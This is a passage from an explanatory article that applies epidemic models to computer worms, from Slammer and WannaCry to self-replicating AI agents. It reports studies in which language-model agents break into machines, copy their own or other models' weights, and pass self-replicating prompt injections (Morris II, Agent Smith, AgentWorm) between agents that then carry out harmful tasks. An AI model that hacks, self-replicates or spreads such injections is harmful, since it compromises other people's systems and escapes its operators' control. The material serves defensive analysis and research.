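At this stage, a susceptible host's chance of infection no longer depends on how many hosts already carry the worm. In this respect the outbreak resembles the poisoned well more than measles. At 55 million scans per second, the number of susceptible hosts halves every 54 seconds, so going from 14,000 infected hosts to 90% of 75,000 takes a little under three minutes. With the three minutes before the peak, the total is about six minutes, consistent with the reported limit of ten minutes. On the original logistic curve, Slammer would have reached 90% less than three minutes after it started.

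The assumption of a constant scan rate per host failed, but homogeneous mixing still held because the worm kept choosing its targets at random. A curve fitted to the first minute would have given nearly the right final total but put the last infections several minutes too early.

### WannaCry and hosts that fall silent

In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. In *Modeling self-propagating malware with epidemiological models*, Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2023) compared how well four models fit 15 traces of WannaCry's network traffic, generated under various conditions. The models were SI (the logistic equation without recovery), SIS, SIR and SIIDR. The best fit came from SIIDR, which adds a dormant state in which a host still carries the worm but is not trying to spread it.

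In network traffic, an infected machine is visible only while it attacks, and machines infected with WannaCry went quiet and later resumed attacking. None of the three older models can represent this well. SI has no quiet hosts, and in SIR a host that goes quiet has recovered permanently. In SIS a quiet host becomes susceptible again, so it can resume only after another machine reinfects it. Adding a state for quiet hosts adds two parameters, which would improve almost any fit, but Chernikova and colleagues compared the models with a score that penalises extra parameters.

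Let d be the dormant fraction, δ the rate at which active hosts fall dormant and ω the rate at which they wake. Only active hosts infect others or recover:

di/dt = β·s·i − γ·i − δ·i + ω·d

dd/dt = δ·i − ω·d

Dormancy leaves R0 at β/γ, because a host that wakes up still has the rest of its active time to infect others, but it slows the outbreak by lengthening the generation interval. In an invented example with β = 2 and γ = 0.5 per hour, R0 is 4 and infections double every 28 minutes without dormancy. If active hosts fall dormant once an hour on average and stay dormant for an hour, the doubling time rises to 42 minutes. A third of the infected hosts are then dormant at any moment, and a defender who counts only attacking machines misses them.

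### A worm that works out how to break in

Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry could exploit only the flaws they were written to exploit. The prototype that Mogensen described for *Scientific American* uses a language model to study each machine it finds and choose how to attack it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The worm needs no commercial AI service because it uses an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), and when the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it can install another copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to one of these installed models.

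Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices. Each time, the worm ran for seven days without human help. The table gives the averages across the 15 runs.

| Stage | Hosts per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 31.3 | 82% of attempts |
| Gained full control | 23.1 | 44% of attempts |
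| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 88% of controlled hosts |

The worm infected 62% of the network on average. Its longest chains of infection averaged 5.1 hops, with a maximum of seven. When one copy failed on a difficult machine, others tried again in different ways, so the worm could spread even though most attempts failed.

The worm took about five days to infect half the network. According to Guan and colleagues, growth was linear at first and then slowed as the remaining hosts became harder to break into. In a logistic outbreak that starts with one host in 33 infected and reaches half on day five, the ratio of infected to susceptible hosts doubles every day. About 4 hosts would be infected on day two, compared with about 7 under linear growth. On day seven, 26 would be infected, while the worm averaged 20.

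Competition for computing power may explain part of the straight line. In these runs all copies shared a pool of GPUs, so if the pool was busy, a new copy would have added little to the total rate of attack. Similarly, a new Slammer host added little once its site's connection was full. Several copies may also have spent time on the same targets. In any case, the network was too small to test exponential growth well, because 33 hosts allow only about five doublings.

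The set-up favoured the worm because every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and all could reach one another. This last condition allows homogeneous mixing, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. The shared pool also meant the worm did not have to set up its own model on captured GPUs, so they warn that the timings may be too short. When they tested that step separately, it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

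On the other hand, they deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide. They also expect better models to make fewer of the coding errors that caused most of the failed attempts. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" in Mogensen's article. He added that defenders can use the same technology to find and fix weaknesses.

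### Carrying the model along

A worm becomes harder to shut down if each copy carries the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to self-replication. They found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded on many of the components and were improving quickly.

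A year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported complete copies, in which agents broke into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working model there with instructions to continue. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that ended in such a copy, was 33% for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model running on one GPU, and 81% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which copied Qwen's weights instead of its own. For the older Opus 4, the rate was 6%.

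A new copy could then attack the next machine, so the spread is from machine to machine, as in a propagated epidemic. At a 33% success rate, each copy must try more than three susceptible machines before someone removes it for R to exceed 1. At 6%, it must try at least 17.

Those models need expensive hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether cheap household devices would do. The two Anthropic researchers report three main experiments:

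- A model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, managed to get a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.
- A 26-billion-parameter model ran across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second.
- On a closed network of eight simulated Android devices, a worm started on one device and tried to copy itself to the rest. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it reached all eight in four of five trials.

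Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. A worm running on such a model would have no central point to switch off, but they expect it to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

Their tests were much easier than real-world conditions would be. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the simulated devices required no login, which is why Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound. The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. The post acknowledges that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as quoted in Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*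 (2026). Saxton then ran a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer, where it followed its three rules but tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, those programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines were left open (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a reporter at *The Register* made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

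Kurtzer's first two objections do not count against an AI worm, because every worm has an author who builds it to spread and launches it. They do mean that the test did not involve a model escaping on its own initiative. The open devices are a more serious problem for any forecast, because they remove most of the difference between contacting a device and infecting it, and that difference may decide whether R is above 1. The separate server also matters, because shutting it down would have stopped every copy, whereas the warning is about worms with no such server.

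The test also provides little evidence about speed, because going from one device to eight takes only three doublings. The success rate is uncertain too, since four successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%.

The TV boxes also make it unclear what to count as a host. A single captured box cannot run the model, so a cluster of 15 can reproduce only by capturing 15 more. At 0.39 tokens per second, the cluster produces about 34,000 tokens a day. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target. If each target took 300 calls of 200 tokens, the cluster would need almost two days per target, and nearly a month to capture 15 boxes even if every attempt succeeded. A doubling time of days would require a smaller model, faster devices or far fewer calls per target.

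### What changes in the equations

For Code Red, one number summed up the whole outbreak, because σ, V and the chance that a scan of a vulnerable host succeeded were all roughly constant for a day. An AI-driven worm needs a version in which they can change. Let i be the infected fraction of all hosts the worm can reach, and v(t) the fraction with any weakness that it could use, including those already infected. If each infected host makes c attempts per day on random targets, and an attempt on a vulnerable host succeeds with probability q(t), then

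di/dt = c·q(t)·i·(v(t) − i)

While i is small, the growth rate is c·q·v. With two attempts per day (c), a 40% success rate (q) and 30% of hosts vulnerable (v), the growth rate is 0.24 per day, which is a doubling time of 2.9 days.

The vulnerable fraction v can rise during an outbreak. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public only after their model's training had ended. With published information about the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. So news of a flaw can make more hosts vulnerable. A single patch was enough to protect a host from Code Red, but a patch for one flaw removes a host from v only if the worm can't find another way in.

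The success rate q falls as the worm uses up the easier hosts. In Guan and colleagues' tests, it ranged from about 34% to 72% depending on the type of weakness. In a hypothetical network, each attempt succeeds 70% of the time against half the hosts and 35% of the time against the other half. If the worm tries every remaining host once per round, its average success rate drops from 53% in the first round to 46% in the second and 41% in the third. This slows growth even if the worm doesn't change, so a logistic curve fitted to the early counts would predict too many later infections.

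Learning can instead raise q. In Anthropic's tests, small models that left notes for later copies raised their success rate at the set-up task from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan. If set-up were the only obstacle, that would nearly double the growth rate. A single early estimate of r could be too high or too low, depending on whether the worm runs out of easy targets faster than it improves.

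Each generation also takes longer. A Slammer host started scanning almost at once, but an AI-driven worm may have to transfer a large file, get a model running and study its surroundings first. If this takes τ days, the growth rate solves

r = c·q·v·e^(−r·τ)

In the example above, a three-day delay lowers r from 0.24 to 0.15 per day and lengthens the doubling time from 2.9 to 4.6 days.

All of this assumes that the worm picks its targets at random. Code Red and Slammer could do so by generating random addresses, but a worm that explores a company network finds the machines its current host can reach. Where firewalls divide the network, or a worm follows a contact list, v differs from one infected host to the next, so no average over the whole network is reliable.

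### The time to a million hosts

One infected host becomes about a million after 20 doublings. The table shows how long this takes if growth stays exponential, and how many hosts are infected if defenders first have an effect one day after the thousandth infection.

| Doubling time | Time to a million hosts | Infected one day after the thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | 2.8 minutes | every vulnerable host |
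| 23 minutes (Code Red) | 7.7 hours | every vulnerable host |
| 6 hours | 5 days | 16,000 |
| 3 days | 60 days | 1,260 |

Neither Code Red nor Slammer had a million vulnerable hosts to infect, so their rows show only how fast the worms spread. The row with a three-day doubling time is consistent with Anthropic's expectation of a doubling time of days, but nobody has measured such a worm outside a test network.

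Slammer spread too fast for anyone to act in time. Many sites began filtering its traffic within an hour, but it had infected nearly every susceptible host long before then. When infections double every three days, defenders have weeks to act, and growth stops if they can clean infected hosts within about four days on average. This is fairly easy for company servers but hard for TV boxes whose owners don't know anything is wrong.

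The 60-day figure is also the least reliable in the table. Code Red's growth rate had to hold for less than a day, and it had fallen by more than half when the worm returned 11 days later. A two-month forecast requires the same rate to hold while owners patch machines, new flaws become public and attackers switch to better models. If the doubling time were four days instead of three, the millionth infection would come on day 80, and if it were two days, on day 40.

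## When contacts are uneven: replacing homogeneous mixing

Few infections spread as evenly across hosts as Slammer did. Most travel along existing connections, and some hosts have many more connections than others. Connections also tend to stay within small groups, and some hosts are easier to infect than others. A homogeneous model ignores these differences and treats every host as average. If the outbreak starts at random, the first case resembles this average host, but the hosts infected later are not a random sample of the population.

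### Why a few hubs lower the threshold

In a network model, each host has a fixed set of contacts, and the number of contacts is its *degree* d. Let T be the probability that an infected host infects a given contact before the host is removed. *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) solved the SIR model for networks that have any mix of degrees but are otherwise connected at random.

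The threshold takes three steps to derive:

1. An infection can reach a host with 62 connections in 62 ways, but a host with two connections in only two. If p(d) is the share of hosts with degree d, a newly infected host therefore has degree d with probability d·p(d)/mean(d).
2. One of its connections leads back to the host that infected it, which leaves d − 1. Averaged over all newly infected hosts, the number of onward contacts is (mean(d²) − mean(d))/mean(d).
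3. Each onward contact catches the infection with probability T, so R0 = T·(mean(d²) − mean(d))/mean(d).

R0 is above 1, and an epidemic is possible, if

T > mean(d)/(mean(d²) − mean(d))

This R0 applies from the second generation on, because the first host has no infector to exclude from its contacts and may have any degree. The table compares two networks with the same average number of contacts.

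| | All hosts have 5 contacts | 95% have 2 contacts, 5% have 62 |
|---|---|---|
| mean(d) | 5 | 5 |
| mean(d²) | 25 | 196 |
| Onward contacts of a newly infected host | 4 | 38.2 |
| Threshold for T | 0.25 | 0.026 |
| R0 if T = 0.2 | 0.8 | 7.6 |

With T = 0.2, the infection dies out in the first network and can spread widely in the second. A homogeneous model with five contacts per host gives an R0 of 1 for both.

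In the second network, 5% of hosts are hubs with 62 contacts each, and 62% of connections lead to a hub. The hubs catch the infection early and pass it to many others. Once they have had it, the remaining hosts have only two contacts each, too few to sustain the infection. Newman's equations predict that an epidemic in this network will infect nearly every hub but only a quarter of the other hosts, which is 29% of all hosts. For the same R0, the final-size equation for homogeneous mixing predicts more than 99.9%. A homogeneous-mixing model will therefore underestimate early growth if it is based on the average number of contacts, and greatly overestimate the final total if it is fitted to the observed early growth.

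Degrees varied less in Newman's own example. The threshold for T was 0.329, compared with 0.558 for a fully mixed population with the same average number of contacts, and simulated outbreaks among 100,000 hosts gave a threshold of 0.32. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* later showed that Newman's theory gives the right threshold and final size, but that its formula for the chance that an outbreak takes off holds only if all hosts stay infected for the same length of time.

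A hub also has to use its connections to spread an infection widely. An infected account that can message only one contact can infect at most one other account, even if its address book has a thousand entries. Newman showed that if T falls in proportion to 1/d, no epidemic is possible whatever the mix of degrees, because each host then infects fewer than one other on average.

### Can the threshold disappear?

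In a *scale-free* network, the share of hosts with d contacts falls as a power of d, for example as 1/d^2.5. If the exponent is 3 or less, mean(d²) grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold shrinks towards zero.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) drew attention to this result using the SIS model, in which hosts become susceptible again after cleaning. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks of up to 8.5 million hosts, with an average of six contacts each, and found no threshold. An infection could persist in a large enough network however slowly it spread.

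But it could persist at a very low level. Here λ is the rate of transmission along one connection divided by the rate of cleaning. Homogeneous mixing would put the threshold for these networks at λ = 1/6. Their approximate formula gives about 7% of hosts infected at λ = 0.1 and only 0.25% at λ = 0.05.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani offered this to explain a puzzle about real computer viruses. Of the 814 viruses they examined, reported between 1996 and 2000, those that survived their first two months infected very few machines but typically lasted between 6 and 14 months, even though antivirus software could usually detect them within weeks. In a homogeneous SIS model, infections plateau at 0.1% of machines only if R0 is 1.001, and it would be a strange coincidence for many different viruses to have an R0 so close to 1.

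The explanation assumes that the viruses spread over a network shaped like the internet. But many of them travelled in email attachments, and a person's email contacts have little to do with how cables connect their machines.

Real networks are also finite, so mean(d²) is finite and there is always some threshold. In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002), the same two physicists calculated that this threshold can still be very low. With an exponent of 2.5 and 10,000 hosts, it is close to a tenth of that of a homogeneous network with the same average degree.

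*Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) shows that in the SIS model, a single hub can sustain an infection even if the network is not scale-free. A hub with k contacts infects about λ·k of them before its owner cleans it, and each of those has a chance of about λ of reinfecting the hub. The hub and its contacts can therefore keep the infection going by themselves if λ²·k is above 1, which for a hub with 10,000 contacts means λ above 0.01. This cannot happen in the SIR model because the hub catches the infection only once, so patching the largest hubs does more than repeatedly cleaning them. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras think the effect matters little for human disease because people's contacts change too quickly, but a company's mail server or shared drive may keep the same contacts for years.

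Researchers also disagree about how many real networks are scale-free. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018) tested 927 network data sets. Only 4% met its strictest criteria, which include an exponent between 2 and 3, while 52% met a much weaker standard. *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018) replied that real data never follow a pure power law. It allowed the distribution to take any shape at low degrees, and classified 49% of the undirected networks it examined as scale-free. *Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) argues that clearer terminology would remove much of the controversy.

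For epidemics, the two results conflict less than they seem to. Voitalov and colleagues counted any network with an exponent below 5 as a power-law network, but the SIR threshold vanishes only at 3 or below, so many of their power-law networks could still have an ordinary threshold. A defender doesn't need to know whether a network follows a power law, because the formula uses the network's actual mean(d²), which can be large even when the distribution fails every test for a power law.

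### Email worms and the networks they follow

Melissa in 1999 and Love Letter in 2000 spread by mailing themselves to addresses found on each victim's computer. Researchers call such programs email worms, although most needed a person to open an attachment and so are not worms in the strict sense.

*Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) used the address books of 16,881 people at a large university to reconstruct the network an email virus would spread through. Users had an average of 3.38 contacts within the group. Some had many more, but the number of users fell much faster as the number of contacts rose than it would under a power law.

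These connections have a direction, because having someone's address does not mean that they have yours. Incoming connections determine how likely a user is to receive the infection, and outgoing ones determine how many others that user can pass it to. The two numbers had a correlation of 0.53, so users who were more likely to receive the infection also tended to have longer address books. If the numbers were unrelated, infected users would have 3.38 onward contacts on average, the same as everyone else.

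Newman and colleagues then assumed the worst case, in which every message infects its recipient. Under that assumption, an epidemic would reach about 9,100 users, or 54% of the network. Only 4,581 users had an address book, so at least about half of those infected could not have passed the infection on. Protecting users at random hardly reduced the outbreak, but protecting the 10% with the longest address books almost eliminated it.

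That remedy depends on which network the infection uses. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues (2004), in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, compared four:

- **Internet addresses.** Inside a company, nearly every machine can reach every other, so all have about the same degree. Homogeneous mixing is a good approximation.
- **Shared administrator accounts.** Two machines are connected if the same person can administer both. Among 382 machines at one company, the degrees fell into four separate clumps.
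- **Address books.** These are the university data, where protecting about 10% of users would be enough.
- **Email traffic.** Two people are connected if they have recently exchanged messages. In one corporate department, defenders would have to protect about 87% of users to prevent an epidemic.

So an attacker who switches from address books to old messages can bypass a defence designed around hubs. None of these four networks followed a power law, although *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* reports one for email traffic elsewhere.

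Zou, Towsley and Gong (2007) write in *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email* that address books also miss mailing lists, where a single address can reach thousands of people. Among more than 800,000 Yahoo groups, membership ranged from 4 to over 100,000, with a long tail of very large groups. The researchers took this as a reason to model email as a power-law network, while acknowledging that the real network may not follow a power law exactly.

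In one set of simulations of an email worm, users checked their mail at intervals and opened the infected attachment with some probability. The time between checks set the generation interval, not the speed of the network. The worm spread faster on a power-law network than on a random network or a grid with added shortcuts, but protecting the best-connected users was also more effective on the power-law network.

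Zou and colleagues also found that equations that group hosts by degree greatly overestimate how fast an email worm spreads. These equations account for hubs but treat each host's contacts as a random sample, even though at least one of an infected user's contacts is already infected.

### When local targets run out

Suppose an infected machine makes ten infectious contacts, on average, before someone cleans it. Early in an outbreak with homogeneous mixing, nearly all of these contacts reach different susceptible hosts, causing about ten new infections. If the contacts go at random to the same five neighbours, each neighbour receives two on average and escapes infection with probability e^(−2), or 14%, so the machine infects an average of 4.3 neighbours.

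A machine further along the chain was infected by one of its five neighbours, so it can infect at most the other four and infects 3.5 on average. If two of those four are also neighbours of the machine that infected it, they are probably already infected. The machine then causes about two new infections instead of ten, even though nothing has been patched and almost the whole population is still susceptible.

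The *clustering coefficient* measures this overlap as the probability that two contacts of the same host are also contacts of each other. In the university's address books it was 0.168, about ten times the 0.017 expected if the same number of connections had been random. *Dynamics of infectious disease in clustered networks with arbitrary degree distributions* (2010) finds that clustering always slows an epidemic. The final size can still increase if the more clustered network also has more unequal degrees.

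Distance has a stronger effect. If an infection starts from one host on a large square grid and always reaches all four nearest neighbours of each infected host in one step, the infected hosts form a diamond. Step n adds 4n hosts along its edge, for a total of 2n² + 2n + 1. If each host instead has four contacts chosen at random from a huge population, the first host infects four others, each later host infects three, and the total after n steps is 2·3^n − 1.

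| Step | Total on the grid | New infections per host infected in the previous step, on the grid | Total with random contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 17 |
| 5 | 61 | 1.25 | 485 |
| 10 | 221 | 1.11 | 118,097 |
| 20 | 841 | 1.05 | 7.0 billion |

On the grid, hosts inside the diamond have only infected neighbours, so only those on the edge can spread the infection. R falls towards 1 even though the supply of susceptible hosts is practically unlimited. The total number of infections grows as t² on this two-dimensional grid and as t^D in D dimensions, which corresponds to p = 1 − 1/D in the generalized-growth equation.

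*Polynomial epidemics and clustering in contact networks* (Szendrői and Csányi, 2004) points out that HIV infections grew as a power of time in American cities in the early 1980s and in Kenya in the late 1980s, before interventions or a general shortage of susceptible people could have slowed them. R must have been close to 1, because growth would have been exponential if R had stayed clearly above 1, and the epidemic would have died out if it had stayed clearly below. Yet estimates of R0 for HIV were well above 1.

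Szendrői and Csányi attribute the difference to clustered sexual contacts. In Eastern Europe, where HIV spread mainly through shared needles, growth was exponential, and they cite evidence that needle-sharing networks are less clustered. An older explanation, from May and Anderson, is that some people have more sexual contacts than others. The most sexually active people catch the infection first, and it then spreads more slowly among everyone else. Growth curves alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so Szendrői and Csányi suggest tracing who infected whom in a well-documented population.

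Clustering alone is not enough to produce growth as a power of time. If groups overlap heavily but some connections lead far away, R is lower than with random contacts but need not fall to 1. Each distant infection starts a new patch, and the patches multiply. Code Red II sent most of its scans to nearby addresses, but one in eight went to the whole internet and could start such patches. A company that divides its network with firewalls gets grid-like growth only if very few connections cross the firewalls.

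A network with no distant connections may keep its epidemic threshold even if it has hubs. *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2008) reports an ordinary epidemic threshold in a scale-free network constructed with high clustering and long paths between hosts. The degree formula would be misleading there because it assumes that connections are random apart from each host's degree.

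### Hosts that are easy or hard to infect

Suppose 20% of the hosts on a network are old, unpatched devices and the rest are well-maintained computers. Each infected host contacts ten others before someone removes it. A contact infects a susceptible old device with probability 0.3 and a susceptible computer with probability 0.02. These numbers are invented.

In the average-host estimate, a random contact succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076, so ten contacts give an R0 of 0.76 and the infection should die out. This estimate is correct if all hosts mix at random and transmit equally, even though some are 15 times as easy to infect as others.

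But old devices often share a part of the network. Suppose eight of an old device's ten contacts are with other old devices. The remaining two are with computers. Since there are four times as many computers, each of them must then have 0.5 contacts with old devices and 9.5 with other computers. A *next-generation matrix* lists how many infections of each type one infected host of each type causes:

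| | Caused by one old device | Caused by one computer |
|---|---|---|
| New infections among old devices | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| New infections among computers | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 9.5 × 0.02 = 0.19 |

R0 is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which is the factor by which infections multiply in each generation once the mix of types has settled down. If k11 and k12 are the entries in the top row and k21 and k22 those in the bottom row, it is

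R0 = (k11 + k22)/2 + √(((k11 − k22)/2)² + k12·k21)

Here that gives 1.295 + 1.108, or 2.40. The infection spreads, although the average number of contacts and average chance of success are unchanged.

The average-host estimate fails because it describes only the first generation. A randomly chosen host causes 0.76 infections on average, but most of those are in old devices, each of which causes an average of 2.44 more. An outbreak that starts from a computer looks even safer at first. The expected number of new infections is 0.34 in the first generation, 0.43 in the second, 0.96 in the third and 2.30 in the fourth. A security tester who infects one well-maintained computer and observes only a generation or two could easily miss the danger.

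About 98% of early infections are in old devices. Applying the final-size argument to each type separately gives a final infected share of 88% for old devices, 1% for computers and 18% for all hosts. Putting the correct R0 into the homogeneous equation gives 88% for all hosts, nearly five times too high. As with hubs, calculating the threshold from the average host overestimates it, and a homogeneous model overestimates the final total even with the correct R0.

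The average can also fail without segregation. If contacts are random but each old device attacks 30 hosts and each computer five, the average is still ten, but R0 is 0.2 × 0.3 × 30 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 5, or 1.88. The average underestimates R0 when the hosts that catch the infection most easily also transmit it most. Hubs are the extreme case, because the same connections expose them and let them infect others.

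The matrix can include more types, and a computer can find its largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying any starting mix by the matrix until the growth factor stops changing. When an infection spreads through carriers, such as mosquitoes or shared files, each entry should cover the whole path from one host through the carrier to the next host.

### Which data to collect, and when the average is good enough

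A contact map has to show the routes the infection uses to spread. For an email worm, these are address books, old messages and mailing lists. For a worm that steals passwords, they are the logins to other machines that those passwords allow. The map needs to give each contact a direction and include only contacts the infection could use within one infectious period.

| Record | Compute | Homogeneous mixing is good enough if | Otherwise, a model based on averages |
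|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contacts of each host | mean(d) + variance/mean(d) − 1 | The result is close to mean(d) | Usually underestimates R0 |
| Connections among each host's contacts | Clustering coefficient | It is close to zero | Overestimates the speed of spread |
| Hosts within one, two, three and more hops | Growth in new hosts per hop | The number multiplies by a steady factor until most hosts are within reach | Predicts exponential growth where growth is a power of time |
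| Attempts and successes for each pair of host types | Largest eigenvalue of the next-generation matrix | It is close to the average-host estimate | Underestimates R0 if easily infected hosts meet or transmit more |

The expression in the first row is another way to write the number of onward contacts. It equals mean(d) exactly when the variance equals the mean, as it does if connections form at random. For connections with a direction, the corresponding figure is the average product of a host's incoming and outgoing connections, divided by mean(d). If hosts become susceptible again and keep the same contacts, the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix of who contacts whom is the better statistic, because it captures the effect of a single large hub.

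Estimating onward contacts from a sample of accounts is risky because the sample can miss the rare hubs. In a company where 9,990 accounts have ten contacts each and ten hubs have 5,000 each, a newly infected account has nearly 1,700 onward contacts on average. A random sample of 500 accounts has a 60% chance of missing all ten hubs, and the estimate is then 9. Complete mail or connection logs avoid this problem.

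Without contact data, an early bend in a logarithmic plot of case counts suggests local spread, unless depletion of susceptible hosts or a change in detection or defences explains it. A straight line is weaker evidence of homogeneous mixing, because spread through a network with hubs or segregated types can also be exponential at first. The growth rate is still enough for a short-term forecast, but estimating the final total or choosing which hosts to protect requires contact data.

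## Prompt injections that spread by messages between AI agents

When a prompt injection spreads by message, the contact network is determined by which agents message which others. Researchers have mostly chosen that network in experiments or assumed one in projections, so their results are better evidence about the chance that one contact passes on the injection than about how fast an outbreak would grow among agents in everyday use.

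### Morris II, Prompt Infection and Agent Smith

Three experiments from 2024 showed that text or images could copy themselves between AI systems. Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988, attacked email assistants that store incoming messages and look them up when writing replies. The tests used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one configuration, about one in five messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, R exceeds 1 only if an infected assistant writes to more than five new assistants before someone cleans it.

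Another test tracked the injection over 20 hops. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost every copy still worked throughout, while the success rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. If 64% is the share of copies still working after the last hop, each hop preserved about 98% of the working copies on average. Newer models have long since replaced both of the models tested.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes Prompt Infection, which applied the idea within a single system, where cooperating agents pass the hostile text to one another.

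Agent Smith used an image instead of text. The image starts in the memory of one agent in a simulated population and spreads as agents talk in random pairs that change every round, so the population mixes homogeneously. If an infected agent infects a susceptible partner with probability q, and a fraction 1 − i of infected agents have a susceptible partner, then new infections in each round are q·i·(1 − i), which gives the logistic map with a = q.

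Random pairing also removes the logistic map's double counting, because no agent can meet two infected partners in the same round. The step rate cannot exceed 1, so infections can at most double per round. If every contact succeeds, infections starting from one agent in a million reach half the population in round 20 and more than 98% in round 22. Such a result shows how an infectious image could spread if agents mixed at random, but not whether agents outside the simulation mix that way.

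### AgentWorm's 2,250 trials

*AgentWorm*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports the largest set of trials. They tested a self-replicating injection on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents that had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. All the agents ran on an isolated test system, where the researchers infected the first agent and then let the agents talk without human help.

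The experiment covered all 45 combinations of five language models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks, with 50 trials of each. In each trial, the infected agent could make up to three attempts to infect its target, each lasting up to eight conversational turns. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the hostile text, carried out the harmful task after a restart and passed the text on.

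| Model | Success within three attempts | Success on the first attempt | Passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| GLM-5 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The overall success rate was 0.63. With 450 trials per model, chance shifts each figure in the first column by three to five percentage points, much less than the choice of what to count does.

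The first column counts an agent as a failure if it saves the text and passes it on but refuses the harmful task. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. An epidemic model would count them as infected because they still spread the text, so the last column is the better measure of transmission. The difference between the two columns is largest for Kimi-K2.5, which often blocked the harmful task after a restart.

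However, if a busy agent gets only one chance to persuade each peer, the rate for Kimi-K2.5 is 0.22 (second column) rather than 0.40. Nobody has measured how many chances infected agents would get in practice.

The success rate depended more on the route than on the harmful task. It was 82% when the infected agent recommended an add-on from a public marketplace, 55% when it sent the text directly and 51% when it recommended a web page. Across the three tasks, the rate ranged from 57% to 69%. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the attack to another agent program, Hermes Agent. The attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the similar route on OpenClaw.

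At least three of the five models already have newer versions: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6. These may still be vulnerable. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which used a different attack, an injection reached 47% of assistants running Kimi-K2.6.

### From a success rate to 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues then projected how the attack would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed each infected agent contacts five peers per "interaction cycle". That gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle with MiniMax-M2.5, and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 with Kimi-K2.5.

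The paper labels these numbers R0, but they are per-cycle rates, which would equal R0 only if an infection lasted one cycle. In the main projection, owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts about 20 cycles. The paper separately gives the figure for the full duration of an infection, which is 21 to 32.

The projection can be reproduced from the early growth rate. As in the logistic map, infections initially multiply by 1 + a per cycle. For a = 4.2, they multiply by 5.2, which is equivalent to a continuous growth rate of ln 5.2 = 1.65 per cycle. If one agent among 40,000 is infected at the start, half are infected after ln(39,999)/1.65, or 6.4 cycles. Cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle delays this to 6.7 cycles.

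Zhang and colleagues say in one place that a population running MiniMax-class models would be almost saturated within about five cycles, and in another that it would take seven or eight. The second estimate is about right according to their equations, which give 7% infected after five cycles, 63% after seven and 87% after eight, with 5% cleaning and one agent infected at the start. Even without cleaning, about 95 agents would have to be infected at the start to reach 90% in five cycles.

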